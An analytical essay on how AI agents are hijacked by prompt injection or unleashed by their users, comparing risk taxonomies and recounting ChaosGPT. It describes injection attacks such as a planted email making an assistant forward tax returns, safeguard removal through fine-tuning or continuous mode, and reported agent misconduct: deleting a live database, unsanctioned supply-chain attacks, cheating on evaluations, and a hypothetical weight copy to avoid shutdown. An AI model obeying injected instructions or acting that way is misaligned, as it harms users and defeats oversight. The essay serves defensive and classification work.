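# Hijacked and deliberately unleashed AI agents: misalignment, misuse or security failure?

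## How AI agents take instructions and how their goals get replaced

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, open the right message, draft a reply, send it and check whether it went out. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and file expense claims with much less human supervision than a chatbot has.

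Two kinds of harm caused by AI agents are harder to classify than others, such as plain mistakes. An agent is hijacked when an outsider plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent drops its own task and carries out the outsider's. An agent is unleashed when its own user gives it a harmful goal, frees it from its constraints and lets it run, as the user behind ChaosGPT did in 2023. People disagree about whether each case is misuse, a security failure or misalignment. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how an agent works and whose instructions it should obey.

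### The loop

In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly in *Designing agentic loops* (2025), as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A language model only produces text, so a program around it has to turn some of that text into actions. The program gives the model a list of tools, explaining what each one does and how to request it. When the model writes a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the updated conversation. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, this cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

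A software firm might sell small businesses an email assistant with tools to read mail, send mail and pay invoices from the business's bank account. Suppose a shop owner asks it to pay the printer's bill. On the first pass, the model writes a request to search the inbox for the printer's name, and the program adds the message it finds to the conversation. On the second, the model takes the amount and account number from that message and writes a payment request. On the third, it receives the bank's confirmation and reports back to the owner. The assistant got the account number from an email that somebody else wrote, not from the owner, and it could not do this job without using information from such emails.

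Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model) and the environment (where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach). *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), adds memory, a store that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. The email assistant might keep a list of regular suppliers there. False or malicious text that gets into memory can go on steering the agent long after the original message has gone.

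Permissions determine which of the model's requested actions can go ahead and which need the user's approval first. In Anthropic's apps, the user can set each action to always allow, needs approval or block. A user might let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval for every invitation. Suppose the email assistant comes with reading set to always allow, and with sending and paying set to needs approval. The owner then sees each outgoing message and payment before it happens. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the company's browser agent, which should ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email.

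An approval step protects users only if someone reads the request. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding agent can instead show the whole plan at the start for the user to edit and approve. A single plan is easier to read carefully, but it cannot show what is in an email the agent has not yet opened.

### Whose instructions count

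Three parties can legitimately tell an agent what to do: the developer that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it and the user who works with the product. For the email assistant, these are an AI company, the software firm and the shop owner. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls them the agent's principals, meaning those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests matter but who cannot give the agent orders. The printer is one of these people, so the assistant should not cheat the printer but need not do what the printer says.

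When principals disagree, the developer generally outranks the operator and the operator outranks the user. Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who hires staff from an agency whose rules of conduct come before the owner's. They do not want the order applied mechanically. Users have some entitlements that no operator can remove, and the model should place less trust in an operator who asks for clearly harmful things.

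OpenAI has a more formal system that gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and nobody in the conversation can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the "developer" (OpenAI's word for what Anthropic calls the operator), the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, attachments and images have no authority.

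Incoming mail reaches the email assistant as tool output, so both companies' schemes rank it below every party that can give the assistant instructions. If a supplier's message ends with an order to pay by Friday, the assistant should treat the order as information about what the supplier wants and let the owner decide what to do.

A principal can, however, give a document authority. If the shop owner says "do whatever my accountant asks in her last email", the email carries authority. OpenAI also says a coding agent should normally follow notes that developers left in a project's files, even if the user doesn't mention them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to call for turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model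 to stop and ask. A flat ban on obeying text from tools would block legitimate instructions, so the model has to judge whether its principal would want a particular instruction followed, and it can get that wrong.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the spec. Training can lag behind the spec or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use.

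### One stream of text

The ranking is hard to enforce because the parties don't have separate channels to the model. The program joins the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and every tool result into one long sequence, which the model reads from start to finish. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this design as the weakness that attackers exploit. Attackers put instructions in what looks like ordinary data, such as an email, a file or a web page.

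SQL injection is an older form of the problem. An attacker types database commands into a website field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written site runs them. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) identifies this mixing of data with commands as the root of many computer security flaws. Websites can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

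Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C. A model predicts the next token (a short chunk of text) in a sequence, with no separate categories for instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close this gap the way database programmers closed theirs. He suggests comparing the model instead to a confused deputy, the security term for a component that has privileges and is manipulated into using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger cannot pay money out of the shop's account, but can write to the email assistant, which is able to make the payment.

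Developers wrap each part of the sequence in special markers that show its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models process these markers. They built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which party it takes a passage to come from. They trained the probes on identical passages in different markers, so that the probes would pick up only the markers. When text that sounded like a user appeared inside the markers for tool output, the probes still classed it mainly as the user's, so the models were identifying the speaker mostly by how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion about the speaker, and 70% of the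 time where they found the most.

Models can tell instructions from data to some degree, and researchers measure how well they do it. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building the separation into a model's architecture, tests models on 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data for it to work on. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either half of the pair. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The result is a score on a scale, not the guarantee of separation that a database gives.

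### The email assistant turns harmful

Now suppose a stranger who has the shop's email address, but no password, sends it a message. After some pleasantries about a possible order, a paragraph tells the assistant to find the folder with the tax returns and forward the contents to an outside address. The next morning, the owner asks for a summary of the unread mail. The reading tool returns all the unread messages, including the stranger's, so the paragraph is now in the same stream of text as the owner's request. If the model takes it for an instruction, it will request a search for the tax files and then an email to the stranger.

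OpenAI describes nearly the same scenario as a hypothetical, and it has also demonstrated a similar attack. The company trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI found this weakness itself and used it to harden the product, so the test is evidence that such attacks could work on a deployed agent, but not of how often criminals succeed with them.

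In the other version of the story, the harmful instructions come from the shop owner, not a stranger. The owner tells the assistant to email every customer in the name of a well-known delivery company and demand a small fee, payable to an account the owner controls. The owner then changes the setting for sending mail from "needs approval" to "always allow" and goes home. The tools all work as the software firm built them, and the owner is entitled to instruct the assistant. But the developer's rules rank above the user's wishes, and they forbid fraud. If the assistant sends the emails anyway, either its training to refuse failed or somebody got around it.

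People loosely use several terms for how these things happen. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. It is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text sits in content that the agent reads, like the stranger's email. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish the two by attacker, who is the end user in the direct form and whoever owns or supplies the outside material in the indirect form. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for a type of indirect injection that leads an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

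A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to pursue a goal its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, the assistant might at first decline to write the fraudulent emails, then comply when the owner rewords the request. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injections, but they aren't the same. Schneier mentions someone who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. That was a direct injection because the customer overrode the dealership's instructions, but it wasn't a jailbreak because safety training doesn't cover car prices. Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking includes more than injection, because a user can get past a model's refusals without imitating a higher authority. Formal definitions of these attacks also vary, as do the taxonomies of AI risk that rely on them.

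An owner can also remove the safeguards directly, without any clever wording. The mildest way is to switch off the approval step, which is no sign of bad intent. Willison calls this "YOLO mode" in coding agents. He thinks it is very dangerous but also the key to getting the most out of them, because constant approvals are tedious and stop the agent from working through a problem by trial and error. He suggests running the agent in a sealed-off environment or on somebody else's computer, but says most people just take the risk. An honest shop owner who is tired of clicking "approve" would therefore leave the assistant in the same state as the fraudster does, and it could then act on the stranger's email without approval.

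A more drastic way to remove a model's safeguards is to alter the model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that fairly light further training can weaken or remove such a model's refusals, and that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs don't apply when the model runs on a private computer. The computer's owner would then not need a jailbreak, and the developer would have no record of what happened.

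### Three labels

Misuse means a user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A security failure means an outsider gains influence over a system when the system's permissions should have prevented it. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals or takes actions its principals did not intend, for reasons internal to the system, though definitions of misalignment vary a good deal.

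The fraud looks like misuse and the stolen tax returns look like a security failure, but the companies and agencies closest to the problem do not all classify hijacking the same way. CAISI treats it as the latest form of a very old computer security problem. OpenAI lists an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website under misaligned goals, in the same entry as an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The questions are which label (misalignment, misuse or security failure) fits a hijacked agent, which fits an unleashed one, whether a single case can have more than one label, and what in practice depends on the answer.

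## How existing risk taxonomies sort the causes of harm

Taxonomies of AI risk mostly sort cases by intent, meaning who, if anyone, wanted to do harm, or by which condition of safe operation the agent broke. The second kind applies regardless of what anyone wanted. The shop owner's fraudulent emails are fairly easy to classify under either approach. The stranger's theft of the tax returns is harder to classify, especially by intent.

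### Sorting by who means harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI by intent, dividing them into four areas and naming a "key driver" for each.

| Area | Definition | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
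| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of the AI system's outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know it would | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

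Shah and colleagues divide risks by which actor has bad intent, rather than by the kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, because defending against bad users takes different measures from defending against bad AI systems.

"Knowingly" includes cases where a model acts on a bias it picked up in training, or where training has led it to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. The AI "adversary" in the table therefore need not be plotting anything. The paper also gives a more precise definition, based on whether the reasons for the harm are intrinsic to the system.

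An owner who tells the email assistant to defraud customers is clearly misusing it. Suppose instead that nobody interferes with the assistant and the owner asks only for a summary of unread mail, but the assistant starts answering suppliers and haggling over prices. That is misalignment if the assistant knew the owner didn't want it, and probably a mistake if it didn't. An investigator would struggle to tell which from the logs alone.

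The stranger's email has no clear place in the table. The definition of misuse doesn't fit, because the user is an innocent shop owner. The assistant may not know that it is acting against anyone, since Ye and colleagues found that models often treat text that sounds like the user's as the user's own. That suggests a mistake, but Shah and colleagues discuss mistakes as cases without an adversary, where ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well. Their example is an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The stranger, however, can keep rewording the email until it gets past the tests. Structural risk doesn't fit either, because changing the stranger's behaviour alone would have prevented the harm.

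Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues define misuse more loosely, as "a human" deliberately using the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The stranger is a human and is arguably using the assistant, so this definition can cover the attack. However, many of the protections the paper lists for misuse do not suit this case. The listed protections mostly keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, by training models to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and guarding the model against theft. Vetting the shop owner would not stop the stranger, and sending email is hardly a dangerous capability.

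Shah and colleagues write that their list of four areas "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights to another computer, which would be both misuse and misalignment. They expect to combine protections from both areas in such cases. They also limit the paper to harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which excludes the case of the shop's tax returns. The lack of a place for hijacking is therefore an error only if someone uses the four areas as an exhaustive list.

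### Sorting by which property failed

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, check every action an agent takes against four properties and count it as a security violation if it fails any of them, without considering motives.

The check has to cover the context as well as the words. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a command only if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Siu and colleagues therefore define the context of an action as the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of its environment, a list of authenticated sources and a map of permissions.

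Their four properties are:

- Task alignment: the agent may pursue the user's objective, and the run so far serves it.
- Action alignment: the next action, taken by itself, serves the objective. A cooking assistant that looks up the user's medical records in order to suggest recipes fails here.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information goes only where the permission map allows. The cooking assistant fails if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

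To state these questions exactly, Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would answer them, called oracles, an idea borrowed from cryptography. One extracts the objective, o₀, from the user's prompt. H_Tr returns 1 if the run so far serves an objective and 0 if it does not, and H_a does the same for the next action. Another function identifies which inputs acted as instructions for that action, and the last traces each input to its source. Real systems can only approximate these functions. Siu and colleagues call finding which inputs acted as instructions an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

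With these functions, the attacks from the previous section get short definitions. An indirect prompt injection happens when

s ∉ S_auth and H_a = 0

where s is a source of the instructions behind the action and S_auth is the list of authenticated sources. In words, someone without authority prompted the action, and the action does not serve what the user asked for. Both halves have to hold. Without the second, a cooking assistant that obeys a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F would be the victim of an attack.

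A direct prompt injection happens when

H_Tr(run so far, o_system) = 0

where o_system is the objective that the operator's instructions set. The user has persuaded the agent to put the user's wishes above the operator's, as when a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain a confidential pricing algorithm. The customer is authenticated, so source authorization holds and task alignment fails.

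A jailbreak happens when

o₀ ∉ O

where O is the set of objectives the agent may pursue at all. An internal auditor might properly ask about the pricing algorithm, so that request lies inside O even though the customer should not get an answer. Instructions for weaponising anthrax lie outside it, whoever asks.

### The email assistant under the four properties

The hijacked version meets both conditions for indirect injection because the stranger is not an authenticated source and forwarding tax returns does not serve a request to summarise the mail. It also violates data isolation if the permission map does not allow data to flow from the owner's tax folder to the stranger's address.

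In the unleashed version, the owner is authenticated, and every fraudulent email serves the objective that the owner set. Only the requirement that the objective lie in O fails. The formula doesn't include clever wording or the approval setting that the owner switched off. It therefore covers any forbidden request, even a plain one that the assistant refuses, because the objective is outside O as soon as the owner types it.

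Siu and colleagues describe O in one place as the set that the model's safety training defines, and in another as an ideal set that training only approximates. The difference matters when an owner downloads an open-weight model and retrains it until it no longer refuses fraud. If training defines O, fraud is now inside it, and under the formula nothing is wrong. If O is the ideal set, fraud stays outside it, which is the sensible result. Siu and colleagues do not have to choose between the definitions because they exclude tampering with training from the attacks they consider, but anyone who applies the formula to unleashed agents must.

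When the assistant drifts with no outside cause, its first unrequested reply to a supplier fails action alignment. Siu and colleagues call a single stray action like this capability misuse. Once the run as a whole has turned to haggling, H_Tr also returns 0, and they call the failure task drift. They reserve the term agentic misalignment for the more serious case of an agent that sets its own goals, such as a cooking agent that copies its weights to another server to avoid being shut down. In that case, the agent itself is the source of the instructions.

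Siu and colleagues do not sort these cases into misuse, security failure and misalignment, so the following mapping is inferred from their definitions. The hijacked assistant is a security failure because an unauthenticated source prompted an action the user didn't want. The unleashed assistant is misuse because an authenticated user set a forbidden objective. The drifting assistant is misalignment because it strayed from its objective without anyone telling it to.

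The property names don't reliably indicate whether a case is misalignment, misuse or a security failure. Task alignment fails both when the assistant commits a fraud on its owner's orders and when it ignores its owner and starts to haggle. Siu and colleagues also count every one of these cases as a security violation, so they use "security" to cover much more than an outsider gaining influence. To choose among the three labels, one has to know where the objective or the instruction came from.

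That can be hard to establish. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant meant to order ingredients adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. They class this as drift, since no external source commanded the purchase. But the recipe clearly influenced it, and a website that earns money from the pan maker might word its recommendation with agents in mind. Siu and colleagues concede that their framework treats an input as either an instruction or not, although influence comes in degrees. Their formulas don't specify where, between a passing recommendation and an order, drift becomes hijacking.

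Hostile insiders are a further difficulty. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker inside an organisation who plants an instruction in an email, on a system that treats internal mail as trusted. If that mail counts as an authenticated source, the attack no longer fits the formula for indirect injection, although it is otherwise the same as a stranger's. The framework would still flag the action because it fails action alignment, but under a different name. Chang and colleagues answer that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it carries, since the user's task and the system's policy still limit which instructions are allowed.

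*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, measures requests against the agent's purpose instead of the user's objective. Its trusted specification ranks the organisation's policies highest, followed by the agent's role and then its developers' configuration, and excludes the user's wishes. Requests are benign, out of scope (harmless but not the agent's job), abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) or malicious. The team gave a classifier a structured profile of each agent's purpose and tested it on 887 examples across 35 agents. The classifier's score for recognising out-of-scope requests was 76%, compared with 8% when it was given the agent's raw configuration. The score combines how many such requests it found and how many of its finds were correct.

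Unlike the jailbreak formula, this scheme separates attempts from results, so an agent that refuses a malicious request counts as having kept to its purpose. But the scheme assumes that the organisation's policies are genuine. In a one-person business, the user also sets the policies, so a fraudulent owner could write the fraud into them.

### The payment card

Siu and colleagues also join the four properties into a single test. An action is secure if and only if all of the following hold:

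- o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr = 1 (task alignment);
- H_a = 1 (action alignment);
- for every source s of the instructions, s ∈ S_auth or H_a = 1 (source authorization);
- for every source s and destination s′ of the data sent, (s, s′) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted flows (data isolation).

One of Siu and colleagues' examples shows a problem with it. A user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for tonight's dinner. The recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. They call this a violation, because only the user should choose the card. They also state that both the run and the purchase still serve the objective, so H_Tr = 1 and H_a = 1.

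With those values, the source condition passes because H_a = 1, even though the recipe site is not in S_auth. The source condition can never be the only one that fails, because the line above it in the test already requires H_a = 1. Deleting it would not change the verdict on any action, although Siu and colleagues maintain that each of the four properties is necessary.

Data isolation might still catch the payment. If the permission map bars a recipe site from influencing the choice of card, the fourth condition fails. But the result then depends on whoever drew the map, and Siu and colleagues present the example as a failure of source authorization. Removing "or H_a = 1" would make the test match their verdict, but it would also ban the instruction to bake at 350°F. They could instead judge H_a more strictly and say that paying with a card the user didn't choose does not serve the user's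 objective, but that would contradict what they write about the example.

The same gap matters for the email assistant's ordinary work. To pay the printer's bill, the assistant has to take the account number from an email. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing invoice in the printer's name with a different account number. Paying it looks like what the owner wanted, so the payment may well pass a check on the action alone. Chang and colleagues account for such attacks by distinguishing injections that change which actions an agent takes from those that change only the content of its actions, and injections that disrupt the user's task from those that leave it intact. A taxonomy that counts only replaced tasks as hijacking would miss the false invoice.

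### What industry lists separate and merge

In December 2025, OWASP, a security community known for its top-ten lists of software flaws, published a list for agents, which it developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). Number one is agent goal hijack and number ten is rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that they and their colleagues designed the entries in response to incidents. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Their example of a rogue agent is an episode at Replit, whose coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes both incidents.

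None of the ten entries in OWASP's list of AI agent risks is about a user who sets out to do harm. The second, "tool misuse", refers to misuse by the agent rather than the user. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes this to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs.

Readers of the list also disagree about what a rogue agent is. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises it as "rogue agent misalignment". According to *OWASP ASI01*, a post by Galileo, which sells tools for AI developers, rogue agents drift on their own, without an attacker. The security company Snyk says that a prompt injection may start the drift, and that the entry covers what happens once nobody can rely on the agent to keep to its goals. Kumar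 and colleagues also include agents that an adversary operates. A hijacked email assistant that goes on stealing files is therefore a rogue agent on Snyk's reading, but not on Galileo's while the attacker is controlling it. Only Kumar and colleagues' reading clearly covers the fraudulent owner's assistant.

Cisco, the network equipment company, publishes a larger taxonomy. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) described OWASP's scope as intentionally narrow, and had separate categories for jailbreaks and for goal hijacking, by which it meant prompt injection. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* merged the two categories under goal hijacking. Cisco said that people could not apply the distinction consistently, that five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably give different answers, and that automated detectors trained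 on such labels become less reliable. It bases this on experience and reports no figures for the disagreement.

Siu and colleagues' definitions separate the two attacks cleanly only for someone who already knows which input acted as an instruction and where it came from. A detector that judges a suspicious passage by its wording lacks this information, and many of the same wording tricks are used in both attacks. Cisco kept the source of the input as a lower-level distinction in its taxonomy because the appropriate defences may differ.

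The revised taxonomy also adds a category, agentic autonomy failures, for agents that misbehave with no identifiable external instruction. It covers excessive agency (exceeding the authority granted), goal drift, and reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success. Cisco separates these from goal hijacking because "the agent drifted on its own" and "something pushed it" call for different controls and lead to different conclusions about who caused the harm. The Replit case, OWASP's example of a rogue agent, counts as excessive agency in this scheme.

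Cisco counts a case as goal hijacking if the new direction comes from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document. That puts the stranger's theft and an owner's jailbreak in one category and the haggling assistant in another. DeepMind puts the owner's fraud under misuse, but the theft does not clearly fit any of its areas. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), an academic survey, separates goal hijacking from strategic misalignment but places both under threats to an agent's goals and state.

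Kumar and colleagues' registry shows how well such categories work on actual reports. They applied the OWASP codes to 451 records of agent incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations, and 350 of the records received more than one code. Some of this overlap comes from their method, which allowed several codes per record and assigned many by rule. The registry also lists a single trigger for each event, chosen from eight options. Three of these are indirect prompt injection, misuse, and autonomous action without an adversary, which roughly match the hijacked, unleashed and drifting assistants. Still, 113 of the registry's 487 records have "other" as their trigger.

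## Misuse: agents given harmful goals and released by their users

The misuse label fits less neatly than it seems to, even for ChaosGPT, an early and widely reported example that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Misuse should be the easiest of the registry's triggers to recognise, because a user has asked for harm, but the difficulties become more serious with stronger agents.

### ChaosGPT

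Auto-GPT was an open-source program that turned OpenAI's language models into agents. The user gave the agent a name, a character and some goals, and the model then planned steps, carried them out and criticised its own work in a loop. The agent could browse the web, read and save files, run code and pass tasks to other GPT agents. Its usual job was to develop a business idea and put it into practice, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

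Normally the program paused after each action. The project's instructions, *Auto GPT*, list the user's options at that point as approving one command, approving a fixed number of commands in advance, or quitting. "Continuous mode" removed the pause. In the AutoGPT user guide, the developers advised against it because the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The user could still end the program by pressing Ctrl+C.

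On 5 April 2023, someone posted a roughly 25-minute YouTube video of ChaosGPT, a modified Auto-GPT running in continuous mode. Its character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* reports that the developers' warning appears in the video, so the user almost certainly saw it. IFLScience, a science news site, lists the agent's five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction for its own amusement, control people through manipulation on social media, and attain immortality.

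The agent began with a plan, quoted by the news site Futurism, to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what followed. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the agent planned a tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then gave the weapons research to a second agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent and told it to ignore its programming. When that didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

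When Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, it had achieved little beyond posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One said that humans were destructive and selfish and had to be eliminated. The other asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, records that the account began trying to recruit internet personalities on 9 April. IFLScience later counted over 7,000 followers. Readers couldn't tell whether the agent or its user had written the later tweets.

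Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT ran on. Futurism calls Auto-GPT an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous, and IFLScience quotes its makers' phrase "driven by GPT-4", but both are describing Auto-GPT in general, which could also run on GPT-3.5 alone. The Decoder says ChaosGPT ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid API, but gives no source. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only the official OpenAI API and names no model. GPT-3.5 therefore has slightly better support, though The Decoder may have confused the main agent with the one it tried to recruit. Vice took the video as a sign of the state of the art in publicly available GPT models. If the agent ran on GPT-3.5, the video didn't show the state of the art, because GPT-4 was already out.

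### Goal, safeguards and supervision

To "unleash" an agent is to give it a harmful goal, remove its safeguards and stop supervising it. Safeguards are limits on what an agent can or will do, such as refusal training, permissions and isolation. Supervision means a person sees what the agent is doing and can step in. An approval step is both a safeguard and a form of supervision, so changing a single setting can remove a safeguard and end supervision at the same time.

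A user can give an agent a harmful goal without removing its safeguards. Suppose the shop owner asks the email assistant to defraud customers but doesn't change its settings. The assistant may refuse. If it complies, the owner still has to approve each fraudulent email, and the software firm still has its logs.

Testers remove safeguards without any harmful goal. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what they could do. No human helped the models during the attacks, but AISI had built the network for testing.

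Users can also remove supervision from an agent that has a harmless goal and keeps its other safeguards. *Known use cases of continuous mode*, part of Packt's handbook on Auto-GPT, gives the writer's favourite example, a personal assistant that runs continuously and only reports back or asks when it needs input. Many people would like an agent to work this way, and the ChaosGPT user chose the same mode.

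ChaosGPT was given a harmful goal and ran without an approval step. The press accounts mention no jailbreak, although the villainous character may have made the model more willing to comply. The extent of supervision is less clear, but the user was recording a 25-minute video and probably watched at least some of the run, so the agent was less "unleashed" than its reputation suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used ChaosGPT to illustrate the danger from individual bad actors, and separately criticised Auto-GPT and similar agents for limiting human oversight, regardless of their users' intentions.

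### Malice, recklessness and stunts

Users have different motives for releasing agents. A malicious user wants the harm. A reckless user doesn't want it, but knows it could happen and goes ahead anyway. Someone performing a stunt wants attention for appearing to attempt harm.

ChaosGPT looks most like a stunt. The user filmed the run, published it and ran a Twitter account for the agent, and its goals resembled a film villain's. But the press reports don't name the user or establish a motive. The Vice reporter found it funny, while someone who shared the video on Auto-GPT's Discord server wrote that it wasn't funny. Futurism found the experiment worrying, mostly because of the human motives behind it.

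If the user released the agent as a stunt, whether that was misuse depends on the definition. Under DeepMind's main definition it was, because the user told the agent to take harmful actions. Under the looser one, which defines misuse as using the system to cause harm, it wasn't if the user was joking and expected nothing to happen. The instruction is the better test for a company training a model to refuse, because the model has no access to the user's motive and the same words might come from somebody serious. The motive matters more when deciding how much to blame the user.

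A stunt can also be reckless, depending on what the agent can do. The Center for AI Safety judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, and that the worst it could do was tweet. If that is right, the user took almost no risk. Someone who repeated the joke with the same goals and setting, but with an agent that could break into computer networks, would be taking a serious risk.

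Recklessness doesn't require a harmful goal either. The honest shop owner who turns off approvals accepts a risk, perhaps a large one, but asked the agent only for help with the mail. If that counted as misuse, so would any careless use of an agent.

### The argument for calling it misuse

Unleashing an agent is misuse, on the simple argument that the user intends the harm and the agent does what the user tells it to, so the fault is the user's. On this view, the agent is a tool, even if it is an unusually flexible one.

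The misuse label fits the shop owner's fraud well because the owner wants the customers' money, chooses the method and stands to gain. The label also points to protections that would help, since refusal training and user vetting are aimed at people like this owner. However, each step of the argument has exceptions.

Except in stunts, a user who gives an agent a harmful goal and walks away intends the harm but doesn't know what steps the agent will take. Suppose an owner's assistant, sent to collect fake delivery fees, finds that polite demands don't work and starts threatening customers with prosecution. Most people would still blame the owner, even though the owner never asked for threats. That is reasonable, because someone who sends an agent to extract money by deceit can expect it to try something nastier. The case for blaming the owner is weaker if the assistant breaks into the real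 delivery company's systems to make its messages more convincing. That harm is of a different kind and has a different victim, and the owner may neither have wanted it nor thought it possible.

An agent with a broad goal has to fill in many details itself, and what it adds comes from the model's training as well as from the user. ChaosGPT's user didn't tell it to search for bombs, recruit a second agent or lie to that agent, although the lying fits its goal of manipulation. The Decoder also reports that the agent meant to manipulate people only within the law, a limit that isn't in its five goals.

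More recent evidence gives stronger grounds for doubt. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target depends on, such as a software package. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These tests involved researchers, not criminals, so they don't measure how agents treat malicious users. They do show that users, including criminals, can't assume a current agent will stay within their instructions. Whether an agent that faithfully pursues a harmful goal counts as aligned is a separate question, which depends on whose intentions alignment refers to.

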